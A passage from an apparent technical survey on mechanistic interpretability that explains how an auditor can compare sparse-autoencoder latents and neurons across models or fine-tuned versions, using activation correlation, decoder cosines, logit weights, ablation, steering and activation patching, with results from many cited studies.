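This argument shows that a firing record can't rule out a difference in how matched components affect the output. It doesn't show how often they differ. Guo and colleagues didn't match latents across models, so their 17 to 35 per cent doesn't estimate how often a match predicts the right sign. Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, and two models trained on similar text, or one model before and after light fine-tuning, may use most of their matched components in the same way. An auditor would have to measure whether they do. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, rates coactivation as weak evidence of a latent's role in a mechanism, and a targeted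 intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence.

An auditor who has the weights of both models can make a first measurement with little compute. They run the same texts through each model, compute the gradient of the same output, and take its average slope along the direction each component writes. For A and B in the refusal example, the slopes would be 2 and −2 per unit of activation. In the shared dictionary of Ognev and colleagues, every latent already has a separate decoder direction for each model, so the same comparison needs no matching step. Signs are easier to compare than sizes, because the two models' outputs may be on different scales.

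Equal slopes would not show that two components write the same direction. According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), infinitely many directions can have equivalent effects on behaviour. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that an intervention experiment can't distinguish two hypotheses that agree on every internal state the experiment reaches. Patching one component at a time can therefore miss an interaction that matters only when two components change together.

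### Using activation scores to find candidates

Guo and colleagues still recommend activation-based scores for finding candidate latents. To compare selection methods, they chose up to ten latents per task and ablated them together on prompts chosen without using the first-order effects. Sets chosen by first-order effect changed the output more than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also changed the output more than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was not statistically distinguishable from zero after accounting for variation between tasks. A good activation-based method may therefore find many of the latents that matter, even though its scores don't show what those latents do.

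A latent with a high selectivity score may still have a relatively small effect on the output. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that, of ten latents that respond to particular names, the three most selective had the smallest effects when ablated. The correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With only ten latents, this could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support ranking latents by how selectively they fire.

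Gradients alone can be a poor guide too. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements true or false under instructions to deceive. They ranked 16,384 latents by how closely their decoder directions aligned with a probe that separates true statements from false ones, and separately by the gradient of the gap between the "True" and "False" logits. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then ablated sets of 16 latents and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

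| How the 16 latents were chosen | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe, weighted by activation | 17.6% |
| High on both the alignment and gradient lists | 12.1% |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% |
| Gradient only | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

Tiwari and colleagues used gradients differently from Guo and colleagues, so their weak result for gradients doesn't necessarily conflict with Guo and colleagues' findings. Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents by the gradient alone, so a latent could score highly even if it was almost never active, and ablating an inactive latent does nothing. Guo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the edit, which for ablation is proportional to the latent's activation.

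An auditor can use activation correlation to shortlist pairs of components, then test those pairs with gradients and ablations. The shortlist will miss some pairs, however. If fine-tuning has moved an old component's effect to a new component that fires on different inputs, correlation won't pair the two, and the auditor will need to search for components with similar effects on the output.

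## Comparing the directions that matched components write

For each pair that activation correlation puts on the shortlist, an auditor can check whether the two components write in the same direction. The check needs only the weights. If the components write the vectors d₁ and d₂, their cosine similarity is

cos(d₁, d₂) = (d₁ · d₂) / (|d₁| |d₂|)

where |d| is the length of d. A neuron's vector is its output weights, and a latent's is its decoder direction. An attention head has no single vector, because what it writes varies with the tokens it attends to.

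### Choosing a baseline and a coordinate system

In a space of n dimensions, the cosines between random pairs of directions average zero and have a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M this is 0.036, so a pair matched by firing would almost never reach a cosine of 0.2 by chance. A pair matched by cosine needs a higher threshold, since the best of 32,768 random candidates would reach about 0.15. These figures hold for random directions, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and written vectors tend to concentrate in those directions. Pairing the same components at random and recomputing the cosines gives a safer baseline.

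The auditor should also keep the sign of the cosine. Some researchers match directions by its absolute value, because a direction and its negative lie on the same line. By that measure, a component that writes d perfectly matches one that writes −d, even though one raises the logits that the other lowers.

A cosine is meaningful only if both vectors use the same coordinates. Two dictionaries trained at the same point in one model share coordinates. A model and its fine-tuned version roughly share them, since fine-tuning starts from the original weights and usually moves them only a little. Two models trained from different random seeds don't share coordinates. Apart from details of the normalisation step, one could rotate every vector in a model's residual stream and adjust all the weight matrices to compensate, and the model would give the same outputs. However, the cosines between its components'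 directions and those of another model would all change. If the two models' residual streams have different numbers of dimensions, the cosine is undefined.

One remedy is to run the same text through both models, fit a matrix that predicts the second model's activations from the first's, and apply it to the first model's directions before taking cosines. The matrix is unreliable for directions in which the recorded activations barely vary. Another remedy is to compare the components' effects on the logits of vocabulary tokens, since two models can share a vocabulary even if their coordinates differ. Crosscoders jointly learn a decoder direction for each model, and a later section covers the cosines between these directions.

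### What the model adds and what is already there

A neuron's output weights form a vector that the model adds to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. If two neurons in the same coordinates have equal output weights and activations, they add the same vector.

Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, compared the directions that neurons read and write in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J. In most layers, the write directions aligned best with read directions in the same layer, rather than in the next few layers as he had expected. Many neurons wrote along the direction they read. He calls a neuron a *preserve neuron* if it writes the direction it reads and an *erase neuron* if it writes the opposite. If a preserve neuron and an erase neuron read the same direction, the cosine of their output weights is close to −1,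 so comparing output weights distinguishes them even when they fire identically.

A decoder direction from a residual-stream dictionary describes something present in the stream at one point, because the dictionary reconstructs everything there. Any earlier layer may have written it, or several layers may have each written part of it. If two such dictionaries have matching directions, both models carry the same vector at that point, but the match doesn't show which component wrote it. A dictionary trained on the output of an MLP layer describes what that layer adds, which is closer to what a neuron's output weights describe.

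*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on Pythia-160M using both kinds of dictionary. The team looked for triples in which a latent from the stream after layer 7 and a latent from the layer 8 MLP output together predict a target latent in the stream after layer 8. They removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured how much the target changed. In 38,125 of 262,735 triples (14.5 per cent), the target changed by at least two of its own standard deviations.

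A high decoder cosine was a good sign of such an effect. Of the triples in which the MLP latent and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70 per cent passed. But in 88 per cent of the triples that passed, neither of the two earlier latents had a cosine that high with the target. The corresponding share in Gemma-3-4B was 54 per cent, although Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates in that model.

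The cosine between two decoder directions misses some effects partly because it leaves out the target latent's encoder direction, which determines when that latent fires. The count of strong effects may also be too high, since a latent that rarely fires has a small standard deviation, and a modest change can be many times larger. Even so, a low cosine is weak evidence that one latent has no effect on another.

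### How often two dictionaries for one model agree

The cosines between two models are hard to interpret without knowing how well two dictionaries for the *same* model agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* trained two dictionaries on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different random seeds. It matched their latents one-to-one twice, once to maximise the average cosine between encoder directions and once to maximise it between decoder directions. It counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

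Only 42 per cent of the 32,768 latents were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Across nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of a typical dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The shared fraction was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was also higher for dictionaries trained with a penalty on total activation than for *TopK* dictionaries, which instead keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token.

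A latent without a counterpart in the other dictionary can still be meaningful. One such latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of its firing predicted where it fires with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its best remaining match in the other dictionary has a similarity of 0.10 and fires on fragments inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

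These results give audits a baseline. An auditor who trains one dictionary before fine-tuning and another afterwards might find that 60 per cent of latents have no counterpart even if fine-tuning changed nothing. The auditor would need a second dictionary for the original model to measure how much of the mismatch comes from dictionary training.

Encoder matching and decoder matching can also pick the same partner when that partner isn't very similar. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries trained on small samples with references trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that sets the number of active latents for a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token, and ReLU dictionaries use the activation penalty.

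| Dictionary | Training tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Same partner and both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

For the BatchTopK dictionary trained on 5 million tokens, the average decoder cosine between partners was 0.454. An auditor who checked only whether the two matchings agreed would conclude that two thirds of the latents had been found again, but almost none would count if similar directions were also required. The small dictionary reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction doesn't show whether the latents were found again either.

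Some of the agreement on partners may come from the dictionaries' starting weights. One of the paper's example pairs has an average similarity below 0.2, and its two latents fire on different things: the word "average" in one dictionary and mathematical formatting in the other. Both latents are number 2782 in their dictionaries, which is unlikely to be a coincidence among so many latents, so the two dictionaries probably began with the same random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* raises a similar concern about Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection, whose dictionaries all started from the same seed. The shared seed may have helped *Mechanistic Permutability* match latents in neighbouring layers. Before treating matched directions as a discovery about the model, an auditor should check whether the dictionaries had different starting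 weights.

### Comparing effects on the vocabulary

To compare components whose coordinates differ, an auditor can multiply the direction each one writes by its model's unembedding matrix, as Gurnee and colleagues did with neurons' output weights. The results, called the component's *logit weights*, approximate its effect on each token's logit. If the two models have the same vocabulary, the auditor can correlate the components' logit weights across tokens.

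Bricken and colleagues made this comparison in 2023, using two one-layer transformers trained from different seeds. They matched each latent in one model to the latent in the other with the most similar activations, and the median correlation was 0.72. They then correlated the pairs' logit weights and found widespread disagreement. For example, the two models' Arabic script latents had a correlation of 0.91 in their activations but only 0.23 in their logit weights.

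The most extreme pair had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation between logit weights. Both latents fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and both predict the full stop that follows it. The full stop was the only token with a high logit weight in both models. Bricken and colleagues attribute the other weights to interference, a side effect of storing many features in too few dimensions. These weights covered tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens, so they dominated the correlation. A negative correlation across the vocabulary therefore doesn't prove that two latents have opposite effects, and an auditor should also look at the tokens with the largest weights.

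Bricken and colleagues then tried a measure that ignores most of the irrelevant tokens. At each position in a text, they multiplied a latent's activation by its logit weight for the token that came next. They correlated these scores between models and found that latents with similar activations usually had similar scores. They concluded that activation correlation is a good proxy for both kinds of similarity in their one-layer models.

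That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary text in a model of that size. If two matched latents had opposite logit weights, their scores would have had opposite signs, which would have revealed the difference. However, each score includes the activation, so some of the agreement comes from the latents firing on the same inputs. The scores also measure a latent's effect only on the tokens that actually come next in the sample, so text without refusals can't show its effect on a refusal.

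In a deeper model, the projection onto the vocabulary leaves out every layer between the latent and the unembedding. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how often the projection gives a clear result. A latent passed if its ten highest tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents passed in the early layers, but over half did in the last layer. In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter passed on average, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. These shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspecting examples.

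Liu and Deng tested the projection by ablating latents that passed and measuring the change in the logit of each latent's highest token. For comparison, they ablated a latent that was active at the same position but had failed the test. The latent that passed had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect on the logit was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other latent. Because Liu and Deng compared absolute changes, this result supports the projection's choice of token but doesn't show whether the logit moved in the predicted direction.

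A latent whose logit weights don't favor a coherent set of tokens may still affect the output. Liu and Deng also multiply decoder directions by the query and key weights of the next layer's attention heads, which shows whether a latent can change what those heads attend to. Two latents with equally uninformative logit weights could differ completely in their effect on attention.

### A matching direction on a latent that never fires

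Two components can write in matching directions without firing on the same inputs. Bal studied this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), using a toy model that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. The model represents 22 of them well, and their true directions are known. Bal trained TopK dictionaries on the compressed vectors, matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the closest decoder direction, ignoring sign, and counted a feature as recovered if the cosine was at least 0.90.

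In a deliberately poor dictionary, one feature matched a latent with a cosine of 0.92. When Bal presented that feature alone in 500 samples, the latent never fired, so ablating it had no effect. Training had given the latent an accurate decoder direction, but its encoder never activated it strongly enough to rank among the top latents. Of the 22 matched latents, 17 never fired for their features, which is Bal's headline figure of 77 per cent. The 22 include pairs whose cosines were too low to count as recovered.

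When Bal repeated the experiment with a stricter computing set-up, 3 of 18 recovered features in the poor dictionary and 2 of 22 in a good dictionary had latents that never fired for them. The two in the good dictionary had cosines above 0.999. All five mismatches occurred because the toy model stores some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line, and the dictionary learns a single latent for the line. For instance, latent 78 fired on every sample of feature 1 and on none of feature 8, whose direction is almost exactly the reverse, but the unsigned cosine matched it to both. A signed cosine would have rejected these five pairs, though it wouldn't reject a latent that points the right way but doesn't fire because other latents fire instead.

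The directions of these silent latents still worked for steering. When Bal added the negative of latent 78's direction, feature 8's output rose by 310 times the average change in the other features. An auditor could therefore use the direction to produce the feature but couldn't use the latent's activation to detect it.

Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published GPT-2 Small dictionary, estimating each concept's direction from a few prompts. Only 7 concepts had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the 7 matched latents never fired for its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens. Checking whether a latent fires takes one pass through the encoder, so an auditor who starts by matching directions has little reason to skip it.

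### The same direction with different readers

Even if two components fire alike and write in the same direction, their effect on the output also depends on how later layers read what the components write. Suppose components P and Q are in different models with two-dimensional residual streams and always have the same activation as each other. In each model, the later layers take the dot product of the stream with a reading vector and add the result to the refusal logit.

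| | P writes | P's model reads | P's effect | Q writes | Q's model reads | Q's effect | Cosine of P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, opposite readers | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | +1 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| Perpendicular directions, rotated reader | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | +1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | +1 | 0 |

In the first row, P and Q write identical vectors, but P raises the refusal logit by 1 per unit of activation and Q lowers it by 1. In the second row, the written directions are orthogonal, but the effects are equal because the reading vector in Q's model is rotated by the same 90 degrees. A high decoder cosine is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for equal effects.

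Within a single model, the later layers are the same for both components, so a cosine of exactly 1 guarantees equal effects when the auditor adds equal amounts at the same point on the same input. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that latents with nearly parallel decoder directions can still have opposite effects. For example, the vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the later layers read only the second coordinate, the effects are +0.1 and −0.1. Trained models do have directions that they nearly ignore, such as those that the entropy neurons in GPT-2 write to. The paper's experiments compare latents by their activations, so they don't show how often such reversals occur.

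Their formula for the similarity of two latents' effects combines firing with direction. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activations into a change in the output. If J is the same on every input, then to first order

similarity of effects = ρ × cos(Jd₁, Jd₂)

Here ρ is the average product of the two activations, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It resembles activation correlation but doesn't subtract the means. The similarity of effects runs from −1 to 1 and compares how ablating each latent changes the output on the same inputs. The algebra also works for two models with the same vocabulary, using a separate J for each.

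In the formula, the similarity of effects can't be further from zero than ρ, so two latents that rarely fire together can't have similar effects across the corpus, even if they write the same direction. When ρ is 1, the similarity equals the second factor, which can still be anything from −1 to 1. That factor is the cosine between the directions after the later layers have acted on them, and it can be higher or lower than the decoder cosine. In a real model, J also changes with the input, so two latents may have similar effects in one context and different effects in another.

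## Measuring downstream effects with ablation, steering and patching

The effect of the direction a component writes depends on the later layers and on the input, so an auditor has to measure it by changing the component's contribution and running the rest of the model. To compare two components, the auditor has to make the same measurement for both.

### Setting up the measurement

Downstream effects have to be measured on inputs where the component fires. Ablating an inactive latent does nothing, so most effects measured on ordinary text would be zero. If the question is about refusals, the inputs also have to include requests the model might refuse.

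On inputs where a component fires, ablation shows whether the output depends on it. Steering shows how adding more of the component's direction changes the output, including on inputs where the component is normally inactive. Patching in the component's activation from a second prompt shows how much of the difference between the two prompts' outputs passes through it.

For ablation, the replacement value matters. Zero is a normal value for a latent, but a neuron or an attention head may never be near zero in ordinary use. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the common choices on one scale. They use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true and a false version of a statement. If the activation is a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, replacing a with v gives a dose of

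λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 substitutes the partner's value. Suppose a is 5 and a′ is 3, so m is 4. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −4, which reverses the signal at four times its natural strength. Setting it to a dataset average of 4.5 gives a dose of 0.5, which halves the signal. Two auditors who both report "ablating" this component could therefore have run quite different experiments.

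The output measure should keep the sign of the change. For a known behaviour, the auditor can use the difference between two logits, such as those of a refusal token and its main competitor. For an open comparison, they can record the change in every logit and subtract the average change from each, because adding the same amount to all logits doesn't change the probabilities.

Latents need one more precaution, because a dictionary never reconstructs the activation perfectly. Write the activation as x = x̂ + e, where x̂ is the reconstruction and e the error. If the auditor replaces x with a reconstruction that lacks latent i, the activation changes by −fᵢdᵢ − e, and the error may be larger than the latent's contribution. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, add the error back after setting the latent's activation to a chosen value α, which gives

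x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

With α = 0, this subtracts only the latent's contribution. Another option is to run the model on the reconstruction twice, once with the latent and once without it. Both runs then omit the error, so it doesn't cause the difference between them, but they measure the latent's effect in a slightly degraded model. Adding the error back is better when the claim is about the original model.

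### Matched controls

Removing any active component is likely to degrade the model's output somewhat, so the effect of a targeted ablation needs a baseline for comparison. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared targeted ablations with ablations of other latents that fire about as often and as strongly. They studied Gemma-2-2B with three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents each, trained on the residual stream after layer 12.

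Their tasks depend on information in the prompt. In Literal Sequence Copying, the prompt repeats a random string of words, and the model has to give the word that followed the string the first time. In Word Content, the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words, and the model has to find the triggers among distractors and give the right label. In one of the other two tasks, the model applies rules about invented categories, and in the other it translates words in a format set by examples. For each task, Hoang and colleagues selected latents that were active at the last token of at least 90 per cent of the prompts, across nearly all the templates. They removed all the latents in each set at once, added the reconstruction error back, and tested only prompts that the intact model had answered correctly. The table gives the results for the TopK dictionary.

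| Task | Latents removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after removing matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Word Content | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Invented rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Each control result is an average over 20 random sets of similarly active latents. Removing the nine targeted latents cut accuracy on Word Content from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine control latents left it at 93.6 per cent, so activity alone doesn't explain the damage. The targeted sets did more damage than the controls in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary. The smallest gap was on sequence copying with the ReLU dictionary, where accuracy was 95.7 per cent after the targeted ablation and 98.3 per cent after the controls.

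The latents were ablated together, so these results don't show that each one matters. Accuracy also would not distinguish between two sets of latents that both reduce it to 18 per cent but push the model towards different wrong answers.

### Firing on a word and producing it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used steering to find out how often the inputs a latent fires on resemble its effect on the output. They calculated two scores for each latent from the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights.

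The *input score* compares these 20 tokens with the tokens on which the latent fires. Arad and colleagues took up to 100 sentences that activate the latent strongly and noted the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the fraction of those tokens that are also among the 20. A latent can have a clear trigger and still score low. The latent described earlier, which fires on "the" in mathematical prose and predicts nouns such as "denominator", would score close to zero because it fires on one word and promotes others.

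The *output score* measures whether steering makes the 20 tokens more likely. Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increased the latent's activation by ten times the highest activation of any latent there. They then found the best-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

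P = (1 − r/V) × p

and the output score is P with steering minus P without it.

When 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were scored, few had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each model, input scores were mostly high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed. Both scores were low in the layers between.

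Two latents from Gemma-2-2B illustrate the difference. A latent in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strength did not bring the concept into the text, and steering harder made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Its top tokens are forms of "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. The few latents with high scores on both measures often behaved more like the layer 8 latent. For example, steering with one whose top token is "contact" made the model write "lenses".

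Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score identifies latents that are useful for steering. They used AxBench, a steering benchmark that pairs latents in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B with the concepts they supposedly represent. The steered text gets separate ratings from 0 to 2 for including the concept, reading fluently and following the instruction, and its overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

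| Latents kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The strictest filter nearly doubled the score at layer 20 but raised it by only about a fifth at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold gain over AxBench's published results, but their scores were already well above those results before filtering. Prompting the model to include the concept scored about 1.07. Jørgensen and Hansen later labelled latents by matching their firing to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, filtered them by output score, and chose a steering strength for each. Steering with these latents worked nearly as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method, but worse than prompting.

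The output score is based only on the tokens a latent promotes, so a latent that works mainly by suppressing tokens could score near zero and appear to have no effect. Two latents with equally high scores may also promote entirely different tokens. An auditor can use the score to choose which latents to test, but needs the signed logit changes to compare them.

### One latent, many effects

A latent's effect can also vary from one input to the next. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts and recorded the changes in all the logits as one vector per context. They used the reconstruction as the baseline for both runs.

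In the residual stream, the removal always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction. If the later layers acted as one fixed matrix, all the logit changes would point the same way and differ only in length. To test this, Hoang and colleagues scaled each change to length one and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts. The average is 1 if every change points the same way. A simple pattern can still give a low average. For example, if four of eight contexts give one direction and the other four give its exact opposite, the average is −1/7. They therefore also checked whether the changes lay along a single line with both signs, fell into several distinct directions, or were confined to a few dimensions.

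They first tested latents involved in recalling which country a city is in. An automated search had selected them because swapping their activations between prompts changes which country the model names. A latent was eligible if it had measurable effects in at least eight contexts.

| Dictionary | Eligible latents | One consistent direction | Some low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
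| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Matryoshka BatchTopK is a version of BatchTopK that trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. Even in the TopK dictionary, barely 1 per cent of the eligible latents had effects in a consistent direction. A further 14 latents, 12 of them in the ReLU dictionary, had effects along a single line but with both signs, so removing one of these latents raised a set of logits in some contexts and lowered the same set in others.

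Consistent directions were also rare among the latents selected for the four prompt-based tasks (3 of 239). Hoang and colleagues point out that this is to be expected of a latent that helps with copying. To play the same role in different prompts, it has to raise different logits, such as that of "apple" when the word to copy is "apple" and that of "car" when it is "car".

The counts come from one layer of one small model and depend on thresholds that Hoang and colleagues chose. Many latents fitted none of their categories. The cosines cover the whole vocabulary, so irrelevant tokens can dominate them, as they can with logit weights. A latent that always lowers the refusal logit might therefore fail the test for a single direction.

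### Comparing two components context by context

If a latent's effects vary this much, its average effect is a poor basis for comparison. Suppose two components fire on the same four prompts, and removing each one changes the refusal logit as follows.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average change | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing A | −4 | −4 | +4 | +4 | 0 | 4 |
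| Removing B | +4 | +4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |

The components have the same average change and average size but opposite effects on every prompt, so the difference is visible only when comparing them within each prompt.

For every input on which both components fire, the auditor should compute the two vectors of logit changes, their cosine similarity and the ratio of their lengths, and record whether the logits that matter for the behaviour moved in the same direction. The distribution of these results is more informative than the mean, because a mean cosine of 0.8 could hide a small group of prompts with opposite effects. The auditor should separately count the inputs on which only one of the two components fires. A useful baseline is to compare each component with an unrelated one that is active on the same inputs.

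The comparison works across two models if they share a vocabulary. The auditor measures each effect relative to the intact run of the same model, which removes differences between the models that are unrelated to the components. Estimating the effects first with gradients takes less compute and covers every context. Patching activations from one model into the other, covered in the next section, tests more directly whether the components match.

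### Compensation after an ablation

Interventions can give misleading results too. The best-known problem is that the rest of the network may offset an ablation, which can make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer from a model recalling facts increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and noisy.

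Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensation doesn't need a backup that switches on after the damage. In their account, some later components already push against the ablated one in the intact model, and removing it ends the opposition. They tested this in four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the dose given to these neurons and measured how much later components contributed to the verdict at each dose. They had picked the later components because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Between the doses of 1 and −1, a component's contribution E approximately followed a straight line:

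E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the signal from the ablated neurons, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they counteracted the neurons even when nothing had been ablated. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9 per cent of the component's range. A backup that became active only when the signal fell below some level would have produced a bend instead of a line.

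The evidence comes mainly from a single-token verdict. In a smaller check on GPT-2 Small, only seven of ten attention heads followed the same pattern, so the results don't show that all compensation works this way. The share of components with negative slopes also depends on how the researchers chose them.

Compensation by later components can make two identical components look different under ablation. Suppose component A adds 6 to the refusal logit directly, and a later neuron responds to A by subtracting 3. Ablating A then lowers the logit by only 3. In a second model that has the same component but not the neuron, the ablation lowers the logit by 6. If the neuron in the first model subtracted 8 instead of 3, ablating A would raise the logit by 2, even though A's direct contribution is still positive.

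Ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect, which the auditor needs to predict how the model would behave without that component. To isolate the direct effect, the auditor can repeat the ablation while holding later components at their activations from the intact run. If two components have the same direct effect but different total effects, the difference comes from how later layers respond to them.

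### Patching a direction the model does not normally use

Patching can also produce an effect through a route that the model doesn't use on its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this for patches that replace an activation along a single direction. If h is the activation on the current input, h′ the activation on a second input and v a vector of length one, the patched activation is

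h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

Their small example network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and adds twice the second value to the third, so the output is always x. The first hidden value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so the output depends on the input only through the third.

If x = 1 and we patch from a second input of 3 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two hidden values, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 3, as if the input had been 3. The patch uses the difference in the first value between the two inputs to make the second value nonzero, and leaves the third value, which carries the signal, unchanged.

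Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt introduces two people and breaks off just before naming the one who receives something. If the two are Mary and John, and John is the giver, the model should predict "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that represents which name came first. This method trains a direction so that patching in its value from a second prompt makes the model respond as it would to that prompt. The table shows what percentage of the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names each patch closed. A value above 100 per cent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

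| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP neurons | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The nullspace consists of directions that the next weight matrix maps to zero. The MLP's output weights reduce 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Removing the nullspace part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, though this should have made no difference if the rest carried the signal. Patching the whole MLP activation moved the logits slightly the wrong way. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a genuine representation.

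Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network gives the objection some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer can give the "illusory" direction the role of the genuine one, so the distinction depends on the choice of coordinates. They add that, in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different parts of the model.

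Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, avoid labeling directions as real or illusory by comparing each patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. They prove that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. The sum is exact in the toy network because the network is linear. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output by +2, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 by −2, and patching the third value by +2, for a total of +2, which is the effect of the whole patch. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together change the output in the opposite direction.

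Training can favour directions that affect the output more than the whole activation does. The usual objective for distributed alignment search rewards a larger effect, and when Tanyel and Ayvaz used it on a small Qwen model, one direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole activation did. When they instead trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect, the two effects were close across fourteen models, so the excess came largely from the training objective.

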